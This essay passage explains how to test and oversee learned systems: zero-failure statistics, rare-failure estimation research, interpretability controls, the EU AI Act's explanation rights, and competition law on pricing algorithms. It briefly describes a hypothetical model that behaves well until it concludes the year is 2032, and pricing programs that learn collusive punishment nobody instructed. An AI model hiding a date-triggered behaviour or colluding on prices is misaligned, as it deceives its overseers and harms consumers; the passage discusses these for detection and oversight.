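Spare capacity may make a system easier to explain. In the main clock-arithmetic network, 433 of the 512 hidden units each used one of five frequencies, so a single formula described dozens of units. No one has found such repetition in the 432-parameter network. It does with 16 units what ARC's hand-built version does with 22, so some of its units probably have more than one function. Wolfram's compact grids were harder to understand than his larger hand-built ones, possibly for the same reason.

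Larger systems also have the problem of ties. D'Amour and colleagues tested a much larger image network that classified 86% of ordinary photographs correctly. Copies that differed only in the last stage of training still varied far more in accuracy on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones.

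## What the cases mean for testing, interpretability and oversight

A good test result leaves a lot open, but simple arithmetic shows how much it does establish.

### What passing a test shows

Suppose a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A system that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A system that fails more often would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians therefore say that a system with no failures in 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

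The trials have to be independent. A network with fixed parameters usually gives the same answer to the same input, so 300 X-rays shown ten times each count as only 300 trials, and the limit rises to 1%. Someone also has to be able to recognise a failure. The pneumonia model's asthma error, for example, would not count as a failure in a test on past records.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose a system always fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test inputs. It has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If that kind makes up 5% of the inputs once the system is in use, the failure rate will be 50 times the limit.

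### Changing the conditions

Researchers usually learned most when they changed something that had stayed the same during training. Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the chip, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the pricing programs new partners, and Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Zech and colleagues tried X-rays from another hospital, and Amsterdam ran its welfare model on live applications. More trials under the original conditions would have lowered the statistical limit, but probably would not have revealed what these tests did.

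A tester can follow the same approach with other systems:

1. List everything that stayed constant in training, and everything that always changed together, such as the position of the coin and the end of the level.
2. For each item, write down a simpler rule that would have scored as well, such as "run right". Then find a condition where that rule and the intended one give different results.
3. Before the test, record the result you expect, the pass mark, and how well the simpler rule would do by accident. The CoinRun agent's successes looked less impressive beside those of a program that moved right at random.
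4. Change one thing at a time, so that a failure points to a cause, and then change several together.
5. Retrain the system with different random numbers and test each copy.
6. Run the system on live cases without letting it affect anyone, and keep checking it after launch.

A live pilot has to be large enough to detect the problems that matter. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, a city would need about 3,200 applications from each group. That is four times the size of Amsterdam's whole pilot.

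This procedure finds only problems that somebody thinks of. Testers can vary many details at random to try to include conditions they did not think of, but a dangerous combination may then turn up only once in millions of trials.

### Failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to measure rare failures without millions of trials. Ordinary sampling can't measure their rate because it almost always finds zero failures, whether the true rate is one in 10 billion or far lower.

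One alternative, called importance sampling, is to make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Suppose a system fails only when six dice all show a six, which happens once in 46,656 throws. A tester who throws the dice 6,400 times will probably never see it. If the tester loads each die to show a six half the time, the failure happens once in 64 throws, or about 100 times in 6,400. Each loaded die shows a six three times as often as a fair one, so the tester divides the observed rate by 3⁶, or 729:

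(1/64) / 729 = 1/46,656

The difficulty with a network is knowing how to load the dice.

Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating how often a language model makes a rare prediction. They used small models with one, two and four layers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They generated random text in eight styles, such as Spanish words or strings of hexadecimal characters. For each style, they chose 256 tokens that a model would predict for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and used these rare predictions as stand-ins for failures. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per style, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

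Two of the methods used importance sampling. One identified the input tokens that pushed the model towards the target output and sampled each of them more often. The other changed one token at a time and tended to move towards inputs that favoured the target, so it could also find combinations of tokens that mattered.

A third method, which worked without finding any failures, split the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

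Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't depend on finding a failure, because finding one can be practically impossible. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never produce fake news articles that convince it of this, but someone looking inside the model might notice that it was checking the date.

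The experiments were much simpler than most real problems. Each input token was random and independent of the others, and a "failure" was a single token rather than a long answer or a series of actions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

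Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, if half of the cases that reach each of 20 successive thresholds pass it, about one in a million passes them all. Their method generally did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, and worse when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore still prefer recombination, which overestimates.

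More recent work has studied larger models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied language models with 8 billion parameters after safety training had made failures rare. They used how this training had changed the models' token probabilities to work out how to make failures common again, then measured the higher rate and extrapolated back to the original one. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead keep sampling from the original model but use more of their runs to continue partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

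Calculating a rare event's probability from the parameters, without sampling, may eventually work even better. In ARC's work on untrained networks, Wu and colleagues found that this approach's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the inputs and failures that somebody had specified. These methods could have revealed how much accuracy the pneumonia network lost in Indiana only if the specified inputs had included X-rays like those taken there.

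### What an explanation is for

How much people need to know about a mechanism depends on what they want the explanation for. Predicting a system's behaviour may not require knowing the mechanism at all. Brown and Young used only the training histories of maze agents to predict which objects the agents would choose.

To repair a system, people need to know which part causes the fault and what else depends on it. Taufeeque and colleagues understood the Sokoban network well enough to make it work on larger boards, though they could not explain all of it. A repair based on too little knowledge can backfire, which can happen when someone deletes the asthma term and asthma overlaps with wheezing.

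An argument certifying that a system has one property must cover every relevant input, but it can leave much of the mechanism unexplained. Although Thompson and Layzell did not know how their circuit stored the length of a pulse, they made a good case that one kind of long-term fault was highly unlikely.

Justifying a decision to the person it affects requires a different kind of explanation. People who lose a benefit need to know which facts about them counted, whether those facts were right, and what would have changed the result. A complete account of the network in sines and cosines would not help them. The reasons must also come from the model that made the decision, not from a second model built to explain it.

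### Controls for a proposed mechanism

Researchers who propose a mechanism need controls, comparisons that would show if the proposal were wrong. One control is to apply the same method to a system that can't have the mechanism. The pricing tables filled with random numbers and the heat maps of networks with random parameters were controls of this kind.

Probes of a network's activity need this kind of control too. A probe that reads 512 units has 512 weights to adjust, which is generally enough to match any set of yes-or-no answers to 512 examples, even answers chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on the examples used to fit the probe therefore doesn't show that the activity encodes the fact being probed. Researchers should test the probe on new examples and compare it with a probe fitted to an untrained copy of the network. If the second probe does as well, the fact was probably easy to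 read from the input, and the first probe's success may have had nothing to do with training.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which activity across much of the visual system revealed what kind of object a person was looking at, but only some of that activity predicted how the person would categorise the object. To find out whether a system uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

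It can take several interventions to learn how a system's parts work together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the left and right halves of a brain region where mice hold a plan for their next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its normal activity soon returned, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. Each half can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one half, they could have mistaken it for unimportant.

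Hu and colleagues also recommend checking whether a result depends on how it was measured and whether it reappears in other versions of the network. They suggest treating even the choice of what to study, such as single units or whole groups, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. Different networks may use different units to carry out the same algorithm.

Tests are most useful when rival explanations predict different results. Comparing pairs of numbers at different distances on the circle could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, but removing whole frequencies could not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report wider calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Their survey lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability research for safety.

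### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some people think nobody should use a system for important decisions unless people can explain it. Rudin would ban black-box models from certain decisions when a readable model does equally well. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, evidence that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works.

London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and that it was still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene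 and retinol, which researchers had expected to protect them. They had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group.

London therefore proposed that regulators approve a learned system for specific uses, as they do with a drug. Developers would test it on data from several settings and compare it with usual care in a trial that measures patients' health, and users would keep checking it afterwards. Choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler could lead to more deaths, and London called a general preference for simpler systems over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

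London also disagreed with the usual lesson of the asthma example. The model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and the mistake would have been using it to decide who needed that care. A readable curve might even encourage such mistakes, because people can interpret an association as a cause.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and a system can't help patients if clinicians won't use it. However, in the apartment-price experiments, people followed an interpretable model's estimates no more closely than a black box's, which gives some reason to doubt that interpretability increases use.

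The seven cases suggest other objections. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, but the pneumonia network lost accuracy on X-rays from new hospitals. London insists on testing in several settings, but this addresses the problem only for the settings that developers include. Reading a model can also reveal a danger that would be unethical to test for, as it did in the asthma case.

London's approach also works less well when nobody can measure the right answer. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial, but Amsterdam admitted that deciding which welfare applications deserved investigation was partly subjective. Unlike patients, who can usually refuse a drug, people who need welfare can't easily refuse the screening, and they can't tell from a low error rate whether the system was wrong about them.

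Tested reliability is a reasonable standard when people can measure the outcome, run a trial without serious harm, and keep the system within the conditions they tested. In decisions about welfare or credit, people often can't measure the outcome, and those affected also need reasons they can check and challenge.

### Simple systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets no minimum size for an AI system. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, but not systems that only carry out rules written by people. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on this definition. They exclude basic data processing and very simple predictions, such as using a past average as a forecast. They also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, but the boundary is unclear.

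Smart Check would almost certainly count as AI, because it learned its curves from past investigations. The Dutch student finance agency's rule-based score might not, although it contributed to indirect discrimination. The courier firm's three-parameter formula could be classified either way.

Amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, confirm that it isn't limited to large neural networks. They list the types of system that approved assessment bodies may examine, with separate entries for expert systems and for machine learning on structured data such as tables.

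Most of the Act's demands apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. Smart Check and many diagnostic X-ray classifiers would probably qualify, but a program that sets petrol prices would not. Providers have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but they don't have to use readable models.

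The amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), they left the Act's general start date unchanged. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General start date, which includes the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as welfare and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
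| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The right covers the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as welfare and credit, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

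Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk in these areas don't apply until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

People may already have a similar right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result.

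A company might meet this standard by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that says the information is a trade secret has to give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

A company could therefore publish every parameter of its model and still break the law. It might also comply without understanding how the model works, by running it again with different personal data. Testing a few chosen changes this way is straightforward, but finding the smallest change that would reverse a neural network's decision can be impractical.

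The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although a 2023 ruling extended it to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It would suit a case like Smart Check better, because an employee was to make the final decision.

Neither right helps much to find bias against a group. Applicants might learn that having several addresses raised their score, but not whether the model wrongly flagged more women than men. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get access to a system's documentation through the authorities that enforce the Act. Finding the bias would still take tests and figures on the people affected, as it did in Amsterdam.

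### Collusion that nobody instructed

EU competition law bans agreements between firms to keep prices high. It also bans concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. But a firm may watch its competitors' prices and adapt to them on its own. Courts treat similar prices as proof of coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

If two firms independently buy learning programs, have no contact, and end up with high prices that neither intended, they have probably not broken this ban. US law leads to much the same result. The economists' dispute over whether the programs punish price cuts may matter less in court than it does in economics, because a program can learn to punish without the firms agreeing to anything.

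Firms can't avoid liability by blaming their software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee. A shared supplier can also provide the link between competitors needed to establish collusion. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice considered a case in which Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking system, and its operator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly.

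Some authorities can act without proving that anyone broke the law. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes after investigating an industry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition that its other powers probably can't fix. If pricing software raised margins at petrol stations, the authority might be able to act without first establishing what the programs had learned.
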